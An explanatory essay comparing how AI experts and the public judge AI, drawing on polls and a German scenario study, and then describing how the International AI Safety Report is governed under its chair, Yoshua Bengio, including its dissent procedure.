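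Experts and the public may agree that regulation could be too weak but still want different rules. An expert might want the government to test powerful models, while a truck driver might want it to protect jobs, and both would give the same answer to Pew's question. Both groups also answered before the November 2024 presidential election, so they were not judging the next government's policies.

Distrust of companies depended on where the experts worked. Among those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same as the public, compared with 39 per cent of those in private business. If the two groups had been equal in size, the expert figure would have been about 50 per cent. A separate survey of AI researchers found a similar split on whether companies should be free to train models on anything publicly available. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25 per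 cent of researchers in industry agreed, compared with 20 per cent of the British public, and that academics sided with the public.

### Men and women among the experts

The widest splits Pew reported among experts were between men and women. Sixty-three per cent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. Men were also more likely to feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (53 per cent against 30), and to think they would one day trust AI with important decisions (58 per cent against 30). Women worried more than men about bias, inaccurate information and misuse of personal data, but both worried about job losses to a similar degree.

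Only about 210 of the experts were women, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 27-point gap between men and women is far too large to be due to chance. The gap also affects the overall result, because three-quarters of the sample were men. If men and women had been weighted equally, about 50 per cent of experts would have expected a positive effect, instead of 56 per cent.

This explains only a small part of the difference between experts and the public. Among the public, men were also more hopeful than women, with 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women expecting a positive effect. Female experts were three times as likely as women in the general public to be hopeful, and clearly more hopeful than men in the general public.

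### What the 2026 AI Index adds

Many people will have seen these results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of a series that collects statistics on AI. Its main chart comparing the two groups repeats Pew's figures from 2024, so it adds no evidence that the gap has persisted. The Index also overstates the gap. Its summary describes experts and the public as disagreeing on nearly everything about AI's future except elections and personal relationships, but Pew found them almost as close on news.

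The chapter also includes other surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, where the public's forecasts of AI's capabilities matched the experts' only 9 per cent of the time. According to the Index, the experts expect AI to assist 80 per cent of American working hours by 2030, but this is probably a mistake for the 18 per cent that AIGazine reported.

In Elon University's 2025 survey about people's abilities and well-being in 2035, 51 per cent of American adults expected AI to damage social and emotional intelligence, compared with 34 per cent of experts. The gap was only two points on mental well-being. Harm was expected by 55 per cent of adults and 53 per cent of experts, even though experts are generally hopeful about AI's effects on medicine and the economy.

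### Other countries

Most of the chapter's new material is about countries other than the US. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 59 per cent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. But 52 per cent said such products made them nervous, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

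Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, with 76 per cent in Indonesia and 81 per cent in Singapore. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them. In India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, more than 60 per cent expected the opposite.

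Trends in public opinion also differ between countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, although both countries remained less positive than much of Asia. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in one year, while excitement rose by 2.

Some of the international evidence is weaker than it looks. Stanford HAI calls South-East Asian countries optimistic partly because more than 80 per cent of people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand expect AI to change their lives profoundly, but that change could be for the worse. People in these countries also report more excitement than nervousness, which is better evidence of optimism. In a University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, more than 80 per cent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI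 at work, but the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

Pew surveyed only experts who lived in the United States, so its results cannot show whether experts in Singapore are more hopeful about AI than the Singaporean public. The gap could be much smaller in a country where most people expect AI to do more good than harm. This matters for international assessments because their readers include governments whose citizens trust AI much more than Americans do.

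### American opinion since Pew's survey

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI since 2024. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked the same question in April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The share who expected more good fell from 38 to 34 per cent, and the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent.

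The 11-point rise is real but partly reflects people making up their minds. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54 to 62 per cent. The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points between them.

People used AI more as they grew more worried about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent over the same period. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. Yet only 30 per cent of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

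*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between the risks people saw for society and for themselves. In this University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 49 per cent thought AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24 per cent thought so for themselves. Still, 61 per cent supported AI research, and more people thought that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45 per cent) than worse (35 per cent). Democrats and Republicans saw almost equal risks.

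Distrust of institutions has lasted. In a newer Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026), 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. The figure for companies was still 59 per cent.

In September 2026, pollsters turned to the risk of human extinction from AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

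On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Support for independent safety standards for AI companies was higher, at 86 per cent. But Americans worried much more about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

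The polls on extinction asked different questions, so the higher figures in later polls don't establish that opinion changed sharply. In October 2025, YouGov found that 53 per cent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent came two weeks later. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance could reasonably be concerned about it, and even call the risk moderate, without thinking it likely.

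Asking the same question again is a better way to find a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61 per cent in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent. Concern about extinction may therefore be becoming partisan, even though general worry about AI was not partisan in the Wisconsin survey. Much else happened between 2023 and 2026 besides the resignations, so the rise does not show what effect the resignations had.

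### Why hopeful experts also see a risk of catastrophe

Most of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to be good for the country, yet the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pew asked people to choose one answer about what AI's effect would be, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of one terrible outcome.

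An expert might see a 75 per cent chance that AI will do much more good than harm, a 20 per cent chance of mixed results and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. That person could truthfully tell Pew that AI's effect will be positive and tell AI Impacts that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent.

In Pew's own results, some experts also expected AI to have a positive effect overall while thinking major harm at least somewhat likely. McClain and colleagues emphasise that 20 per cent of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35 per cent of the public. But another 30 per cent of experts thought it somewhat likely, for a total of 50 per cent. Because 56 per cent expected a positive effect overall, and the two groups add up to 106 per cent, at least 6 per cent of experts must have given both answers, and the true overlap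 could be much larger.

The surveys also covered different periods. Pew asked about the next 20 years, whereas the main AI Impacts question had no deadline. An expert who thinks AI will become dangerous in 40 years could still expect the next 20 to go well. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought most of this century's extinction risk would come after 2050, later than the period Pew asked about.

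The samples also differed. Pew's list was limited to the United States and, unlike AI Impacts', included ethicists and speakers at business events. But this can't be the main explanation, because hope and fear also appeared together among the AI Impacts respondents alone.

The wording of a question can reverse which group looks more worried. In Pew's survey, 67 per cent of the public thought major harm to humans at least somewhat likely, compared with 50 per cent of experts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the experts' median estimate was far higher than the public's. The two questions cover similar periods, but "major harm" could include lost jobs and damaged friendships, which worry the public more than they worry experts. The Institute's question counted only deaths and financial damage. The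 public also expects slower progress, which is a reason to think a large accident less likely.

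## Why the public and experts judge AI differently

Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, even though both groups distrust the companies and governments in charge of it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this gap, and which are right matters to anyone writing an assessment. A clear report might change the minds of people who lack information, but probably not of people who want different things from technology.

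| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The public knows less | People who learn about AI move towards the experts' view |
| The public cares about more features of a risk | People fear AI most where it is unfamiliar or takes control away from them |
| The groups weigh benefits and risks differently | People who see the same risk and the same benefit still reach different verdicts |
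| Experts are enthusiasts, or profit from AI | Experts with less to gain think more like the public |
| The public distrusts those in charge | People with little trust expect more harm, and experts have more trust |

### Lack of knowledge

Many AI researchers favour the first explanation. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. About 5 per cent named the public's poor understanding of it, more than the 3 per cent who named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think ignorance is a poor explanation for public mistrust, because social scientists have studied this explanation for other technologies and found it flawed.

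Studies conflict on whether people who know more about AI see less risk in it. Some have found that people with more technical skill trust AI more, and that computer science students see less risk in it than the general public does. But students who choose computer science probably liked computers already. Another study found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI.

In *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared people's objective knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it, using data from several countries and six further studies. Those who knew least were usually the most willing, although most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues think this is because people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities.

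This weakens the lack-of-knowledge explanation but doesn't refute it, because the evidence concerns willingness to use AI, while experts and the public disagree about how AI will affect society. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to harm society.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

The psychologist Paul Slovic suggested that the public and experts may mean different things by "risk". In *Perception of risk* (1987), he argued that regulators need to understand how people think about hazards, because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

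*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. The researchers repeatedly found three groups of characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together, which they called dread risk, unknown risk and the number of people exposed.

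*High impact low probability events* associates dread with fear, possible catastrophe, and benefits that go to people other than those who bear the risk. Unknown risks are new hazards that people can't observe and whose harm may be delayed. Laypeople's judgements of risk closely follow these characteristics, whereas experts focus on estimated deaths.

Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* gives an example from the United States. In 1987, experts at the Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems and put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In opinion polls from around then, the public ranked radon much lower and put chemical waste and water pollution first.

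Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Anyone who thinks chemical waste kills more people than radon may be wrong. But someone could know the death rates and still want the government to deal with chemical waste first, because a company chose to dump it and the neighbours had no say.

Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* describes the prevailing theory of why experts and the public disagree about risk, then offers a rival. According to the prevailing theory, experts look at a narrow range of measurable consequences, while ordinary people also care about whether a risk is voluntary, whether the authorities have earned their trust, and what will happen to future generations.

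AI seems to fit Slovic's account well. It is new and hard to inspect, companies introduce it without asking the people it affects, and some scientists think it could kill everyone. But with nine characteristics to choose from, a researcher can explain almost any fear after the fact. A better test is to compare two uses of AI that differ mainly in how much control people keep.

### The study of 71 scenarios

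A German study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (*AI & Society*, April 2026), makes such comparisons possible. An earlier version, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), gives the full results.

Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wrote 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales, judging how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100.

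The public sample consisted of 1,100 German adults from a survey panel, roughly representative in age, gender, region and social status. The researchers recruited experts by contacting about 450 academics, starting with their own networks, and encouraging them to forward the invitation. They kept 119 responses, 77 of them from people in Germany. These experts had typically worked on AI for five years. Of the 119, 62 described their own expertise as "basic knowledge" or "well-informed" rather than "expert" or "recognised authority", so the sample represents ordinary academics more than leading figures.

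Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that participants answered in early 2023. That was only months after the release of ChatGPT, and both groups may think differently now.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

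The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and less bad overall than the public did. The negative averages for value don't show that either group disliked AI, because the researchers chose the scenarios, many of which were unpleasant.

These differences are real but small compared with the differences between individuals. Whether someone was an expert or a member of the public accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the four ratings combined. The groups also largely agreed on which scenarios were better, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings.

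The table shows some of the widest gaps.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 | −32 | 46 | −14 |
| makes our society more sustainable | 32 | −3 | 67 | 8 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 39 | −15 |
| flies aeroplanes autonomously | 45 | 25 | 44 | −7 |
| is humorous | 44 | −18 | 32 | 10 |
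| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | −59 | −33 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | −78 | −40 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts thought it unlikely. Both groups thought the destruction of humanity was unlikely, but the experts were much surer of this. The experts also rated that outcome more negatively than the public did, although the paper's text says the opposite.

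The experts saw more risk than the public did in AI monitoring people's behaviour in public and in AI writing the news. They were also much more likely to expect AI to favour certain groups of people, and they saw a greater personal risk in that (62 against 38). Experts know of existing problems in these areas, so lack of knowledge may sometimes make the public *less* worried.

Two medical scenarios test Slovic's idea about control. The public rated the value of AI that "carries out medical diagnoses" at +16 and AI that "decides on medical treatments" at −15. They rated the personal risk at 21 for diagnosis and 46 for treatment. A patient or doctor can ignore a diagnosis, but has less say if the AI also chooses the treatment. Experts also rated the value of treatment decisions lower than diagnosis, at +39 compared with +61, but their rating was still positive.

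Petrova reports that the researchers found the same division across the whole list of scenarios, with supportive systems such as health monitors in one cluster and autonomous systems that make political decisions or direct wars in the other. Experts and the public both recognised the clusters, but the public was quicker to treat everything in the autonomous cluster as a severe threat. This supports Slovic's account, although the researchers did not ask participants directly about dread, familiarity or control.

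Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so an expert average could easily be wrong by 25 points in either direction. The risk ratings are also hard to interpret because they seem to mix how bad an event would be with how likely it is. Experts gave AI that writes scientific articles a higher personal risk (42) than AI that destroys humanity (31), presumably because they thought extinction was unlikely.

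### How each group weighs benefits and risks

Brauner and colleagues thought the groups might also differ in how they combine risks and benefits into an overall verdict. To test this, they took each person's average ratings and used regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. With the ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, the formulas were:

Experts: value = −0.101 − (0.195 × risk) + (0.623 × benefit)

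Public: value = −0.036 − (0.361 × risk) + (0.703 × benefit)

The numbers in front of risk and benefit are weights. Experts gave a benefit about three times as much weight as an equal risk, while the public gave it about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risks more heavily.

One scenario shows how the formulas work. The groups saw almost the same personal risk in AI that "decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations", which the experts rated 0.563 and the public 0.580. The experts considered it neither useful nor useless (−0.023), while the public considered it fairly useless (−0.297). The predicted verdicts are:

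Experts: −0.101 − (0.195 × 0.563) + (0.623 × −0.023) = −0.225

Public: −0.036 − (0.361 × 0.580) + (0.703 × −0.297) = −0.454

The actual ratings were −0.218 and −0.455, very close to what the formulas predict. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how dangerous it is to let AI hire and fire people, yet the member of the public would typically dislike the idea about twice as much.

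But most of that difference arises because the public saw less benefit in the technology than experts did. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives a verdict of −0.399, so adopting the experts' way of weighing risks and benefits would close only about a quarter of the gap.

When the same exercise uses the averages for all 71 scenarios, the public's formula gives a value of −0.198 for the public's ratings, and the experts' formula gives −0.201 for those same ratings. The experts put less weight on risk, but their formula also starts from a lower value, and the two differences almost cancel out. The different weights are among the study's main findings, but they explain almost none of the average gap in value.

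The difference in perceived benefit explains most of the gap. Depending on the formula, it accounts for 13 or 14 points, and the difference in perceived risk accounts for 3 to 6. The contrast in weights also almost disappears when the researchers compare scenarios instead of people, with a weight on risk of −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public.

These formulas describe patterns in the answers and don't prove that one opinion causes another. People who like a technology tend to rate it as both useful and safe, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Some people may therefore have rated AI as useless because they already disliked it. The affect heuristic was stronger among the public, whose ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts.

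Still, O'Donovan and colleagues found the same pattern by a different method, comparing their survey of researchers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. But less than 1 per cent of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to timing.

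### What information and experience change

If the public sees fewer benefits because it knows less, teaching people about AI should change their minds. People who use AI are more hopeful about it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyses a survey of American adults from August 2024. Users of generative AI had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's effects, compared with non-users of the same age, gender, education, income and politics. But a single survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimists are more willing to try it.

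Experiments can test whether information about AI changes people's views of its risks, because researchers randomly assign who receives it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. Participants in the third answered all three questions.

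Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was too small to clearly distinguish from chance. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them thought such harms would matter slightly less, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect when they repeated the test with more people.

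Reading the headlines changed what people believed AI could do, but every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments measured only the response to a handful of headlines, so they can't show how years of alarming news would affect people's beliefs, or how much people would remember a week later.

The results also suggest that, despite complaints, talk of extinction doesn't distract individual readers from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk could still affect which problems regulators and funders attend to, an effect that an experiment on headlines can't measure.

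Courses give people more than a few minutes to learn about AI. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) describes students who began the course afraid that AI would take jobs in their field. After working with it, some were less afraid because they no longer thought it could replace them. One was less concerned about the technology but still worried that companies would abuse it.

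*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reports that computer science students also became more comfortable with AI after a practical class. They used it more to find errors in their programs, but not for graded work in general, and some worried about becoming dependent on it. Both studies compared students before and after, so the students might have become more comfortable anyway as AI grew more familiar. Students can also be comfortable using AI without believing that it will be good for society.

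These results give the lack-of-knowledge explanation some support, since experience seems to reduce fear of the unknown, but they don't suggest that information alone would close the gap. Experts have far more information than a course could provide, yet still disagree with one another. When Field randomly assigned experts to read warnings about technology, the warnings had no detectable effect.

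A more decisive experiment would be to teach randomly selected members of the public how AI works, then ask them separately what they expect it to do and whether they would welcome it. If the course changed what they expected but not whether they would welcome it, lack of knowledge could not be the main reason the public and experts judge AI differently.

### Experts' enthusiasm and interests

Experts, rather than the public, might have the distorted view. People who find AI exciting are more likely to study it, and those who work on it benefit from its success. Either factor could make experts too optimistic.

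O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. None of the company researchers named AI's environmental impact as their main worry, compared with 2 per cent of those in universities and research organisations. These findings are some evidence that company researchers try to protect their employers. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype and job losses, which you would not expect if that were their aim.

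Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the experts in the German study were academics and still valued AI more highly than the public did. Academics can gain grants and prestige from AI, but they have less to lose than someone with shares in an AI company.

Most AI scientists aren't simply enthusiastic about AI either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which Bao and two co-authors sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 21 per cent of the scientists were mainly positive, compared with 4 per cent of the public. But the largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, which would be unlikely if enthusiasm had blinded them. That share was about twice as large as the public's.

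Demographic differences between experts and the public still matter. In the German study, the experts had a median age of 36.5 and 78 per cent were men, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and about half were men. Brauner and colleagues did not adjust for these differences when they compared the groups. In the American data from August 2024, women were more pessimistic than otherwise similar men. Some of the German gap may therefore reflect the experts' age and gender, although gender explained only a small part of the gap in Pew's survey.

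Experts also have different lives from most of the people AI will affect. The experts in the German study were more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs (57 against 46), and rated the personal risk about the same. Yet they considered this outcome neither good nor bad overall (+3), while the public considered it clearly bad (−34). A likely reason is that the experts expected to be all right themselves. They rated the risk of AI threatening their own professional future low (−13), while the public rated it higher (+15). Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the experts expected more job losses than the public did.

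### Distrust of the people in charge

People can understand a technology and still fear it because they distrust those who control it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a closer analysis of the German public's answers, lists the three scenarios they considered riskiest: criminals misusing AI, AI supervising people's private lives and AI determining warfare. Two of these are things people have always done to each other with the technology they had. The public rated all three as riskier for themselves than losing control of AI or AI destroying humanity.

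Trust also affects whether people support AI regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who looked for information about AI were more aware of European regulation, but that their support for regulation depended more on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions. An information campaign might therefore raise awareness of a law without increasing support for it.

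Distrust alone is a less convincing explanation for why the public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, because Pew found that experts distrust companies and governments nearly as much as the public does.

Distrust may still matter, depending on people's circumstances. A researcher who distrusts an AI company can often test its product or find a job elsewhere. A warehouse worker whose employer buys the same product has fewer options, so the same distrust gives the worker more reason to expect harm. None of these surveys tested this directly, but researchers could do so by comparing experts and laypeople with equally secure jobs.

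### When the public could be right

The best-supported conclusion is that experts and the public disagree mainly about AI's benefits, and probably about who will receive them. The public also seems troubled by a lack of control, as Slovic's work would predict. Ignorance explains some of the gap, especially in beliefs about what AI can do. The difference in how the two groups weigh risks and benefits explains very little, and neither profit nor distrust explains much by itself.

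Some of the public's opinions about AI are predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. Experts and superforecasters have so far predicted events much more accurately than the public, which is a good reason to prefer their view of how quickly AI will improve. By 2033, it will also be clear whether many of the German scenarios have happened.

Experts disagree with each other even about predictions. The academics in the German study thought that people were unlikely to lose control of AI within ten years, while the public thought it likely. Hinton and Christiano are closer to the public on this question. A member of the public's fear of losing control isn't wrong just because they can't explain the technical reasons for it.

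People may also know more than experts about their own lives. An economist might correctly predict that AI will make a country richer, while a 58-year-old translator correctly predicts that she won't share in the gains. If a pollster asks them both whether AI will be good for people, they will give different answers, though neither is wrong.

Other opinions are about what people value, and better predictions won't settle those. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers were less willing than the British public to give up accuracy for AI systems that can explain their decisions. Suppose a bank's AI system makes fewer bad loans than its staff did but can't tell customers why it rejected them. A researcher and a customer could agree on how accurate the system is and still disagree about whether the bank should use it.

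## The International AI Safety Report: independent writers under one chair

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, decides how it describes disagreements among experts. His writers draft the text and governments nominate people to comment on it, but Bengio has the final say over every sentence.

### The case for this design

At the end of the Bletchley summit, the UK government promised to publish an "international, independent and inclusive" report before the next summit, which turned out to be only six months away. It was hard to do both, because each government that has to agree to a report makes it more international but can also delay it or ask for changes.

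The report was designed so that governments would advise the scientists writing it, who would decide its content. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to give the writers "complete independence". He also thanked the governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel for comments that broadened and strengthened the text.

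In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on his website, Bengio followed Sunak in naming the climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration. But the new report skipped the IPCC's best-known procedure, line-by-line approval, in which government delegates agree on each sentence of a summary before publication. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write that the IPCC's whole process usually takes five to seven years. On that schedule, a report commissioned at Bletchley would appear between late 2028 and late 2030, whereas Bengio's team published its interim report in six and a half months.

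The other advantage is that scientists control the text. As Pouget and colleagues explain, policymakers who help to write an assessment are more likely to accept it, but their political interests can dilute the findings. The danger is greatest when the evidence is uncertain, for example when scientists have to judge how likely a future event is, as much of the research on AI risk requires.

Governments still see drafts early and can object to them. Their nominees comment on the text but don't write it. When the UK government announced the panel in February 2024, it quoted Bengio as saying that the countries would "all have a hand in its writing", which was an exaggeration.

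### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the report's principles and procedures. Under these rules, each country invited to the Bletchley summit nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the European Union and the United Nations. The chair cannot refuse a nominee, and the rules set no qualifications for nominees.

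The panel therefore mixes government employees with people from outside government. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes a professor from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, and the official in charge of foreign relations at Türkiye's industry ministry. About half of the named members worked for a government or the EU. Members are also supposed to promote the report's findings in their own countries, which could be awkward for anyone who had objected to them.

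Bengio appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on whom to choose. He can pick people for their knowledge of a subject, whatever their rank. For example, Stephen Casper, whom CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) introduces as a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the 2026 edition's section on technical safeguards.

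The chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The rules contain no procedure for choosing or replacing a chair, and Bengio has led every edition.

The panel meets at least twice while the writers work, with Bengio presiding. The secretariat collects the members' comments and coordinates the changes. Writers may cite research that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but they should use only high-quality sources and acknowledge the limits of the evidence.

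The writers also have to state where experts agree, where they disagree and why, which is harder than just reporting that opinions differ. The interim report attributed many disputes about large-scale risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work.

Another rule forbids policy recommendations. Writers can report how often attackers get past a safeguard, but can't tell governments to make that safeguard compulsory. The boundary is not always clear. In its conclusion, the interim report appealed to the precautionary principle and found "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks, which sounds a lot like a recommendation. Since the chair controls the wording, he decides whether a sentence counts as a recommendation.

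The last three paragraphs deal with disputes. Bengio and the secretariat first look for wording the whole panel can accept. If they can't find any, Bengio decides. The members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This recorded dissent is the only formal power the panel has over the finished text. Suppose 20 members thought a chapter exaggerated the danger of job losses. The rules don't provide for a vote, so 20 objectors have no more formal power than one. Bengio, as chair, could leave the chapter as it was, and each objector could add a note. But a page of such notes would be embarrassing, which gives him a good reason to compromise.

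Readers learn little about disputes that end earlier, because the rules call for an open process but don't require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the chair's replies. Only panel members have a right to a note, so a writer or senior adviser who loses an argument has no similar right. If a report has no notes, everyone may have agreed, or those who disagreed may have thought a note wasn't worth the trouble.

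### One person's judgement

Pouget and colleagues praised the interim report but listed several weaknesses. The UK had set the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The writers could use only published sources and had no way to take in companies' private data, classified information or the public's views. They call such limitations inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project. One of the paper's two dozen authors, Kwan Yee Ng, had also written for the interim report, so the paper was not an entirely outside view.

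Bengio has warned publicly that AI could escape human control, and as chair he makes the final decision on how the report describes that risk. Under the same rules, a chair who shared Yann LeCun's optimism could have picked other writers and published a more reassuring report.

The rules call for experts with a breadth of views, and Bengio has appointed people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks keeping control of AI does not seem particularly hard, has been a senior adviser on every edition. His co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write both full reports. Paul Christiano, who fears an AI takeover within a few years, advised on the interim report before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. Including such critics is decent protection against a one-sided text, but it depends on the chair's willingness to appoint them and listen to them.

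The reports describe the arrangement slightly differently from the rules. Each edition states that the experts who wrote it, led by Bengio, jointly had full discretion over its content. The difference would matter only if Bengio and the writers disagreed, in which case the rules would favour him as chair.

The UK government meant the procedures to be temporary. One paragraph limits them to the interim report and the first full report, and another calls for a review before any further reports are published. No revised version seems to exist. The UK government's web page for the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), recorded only one change by July 2025, to the list of panel members. By then the page also announced a second full report, which appears to have followed the procedures written for the earlier reports.

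Practice has nevertheless changed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gained a seat on the panel, and outside organisations began to review drafts. Since October 2025, every publication has stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy.

### Ireland's objection

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder, was Ireland's nominee to the panel. He was the only one of its 32 members to have a disagreement printed in the interim report.

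The first of his two complaints was that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as undecided, but he worried that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would reduce the report's influence on policymakers.

The second was about what Seoighe considered a significant omission from the report. He wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the information people receive, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to explain how assessing human rights before developing or deploying an AI system could reduce its risks.

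Bengio followed the procedure and printed both notes under the heading "Differing views", between the conclusion and the glossary. The notes are short third-person summaries without examples of the language Seoighe disliked, and Bengio did not add a reply. A reader can tell that one member objected, but not to which passages, whether other members sympathised or why the chair was unpersuaded.

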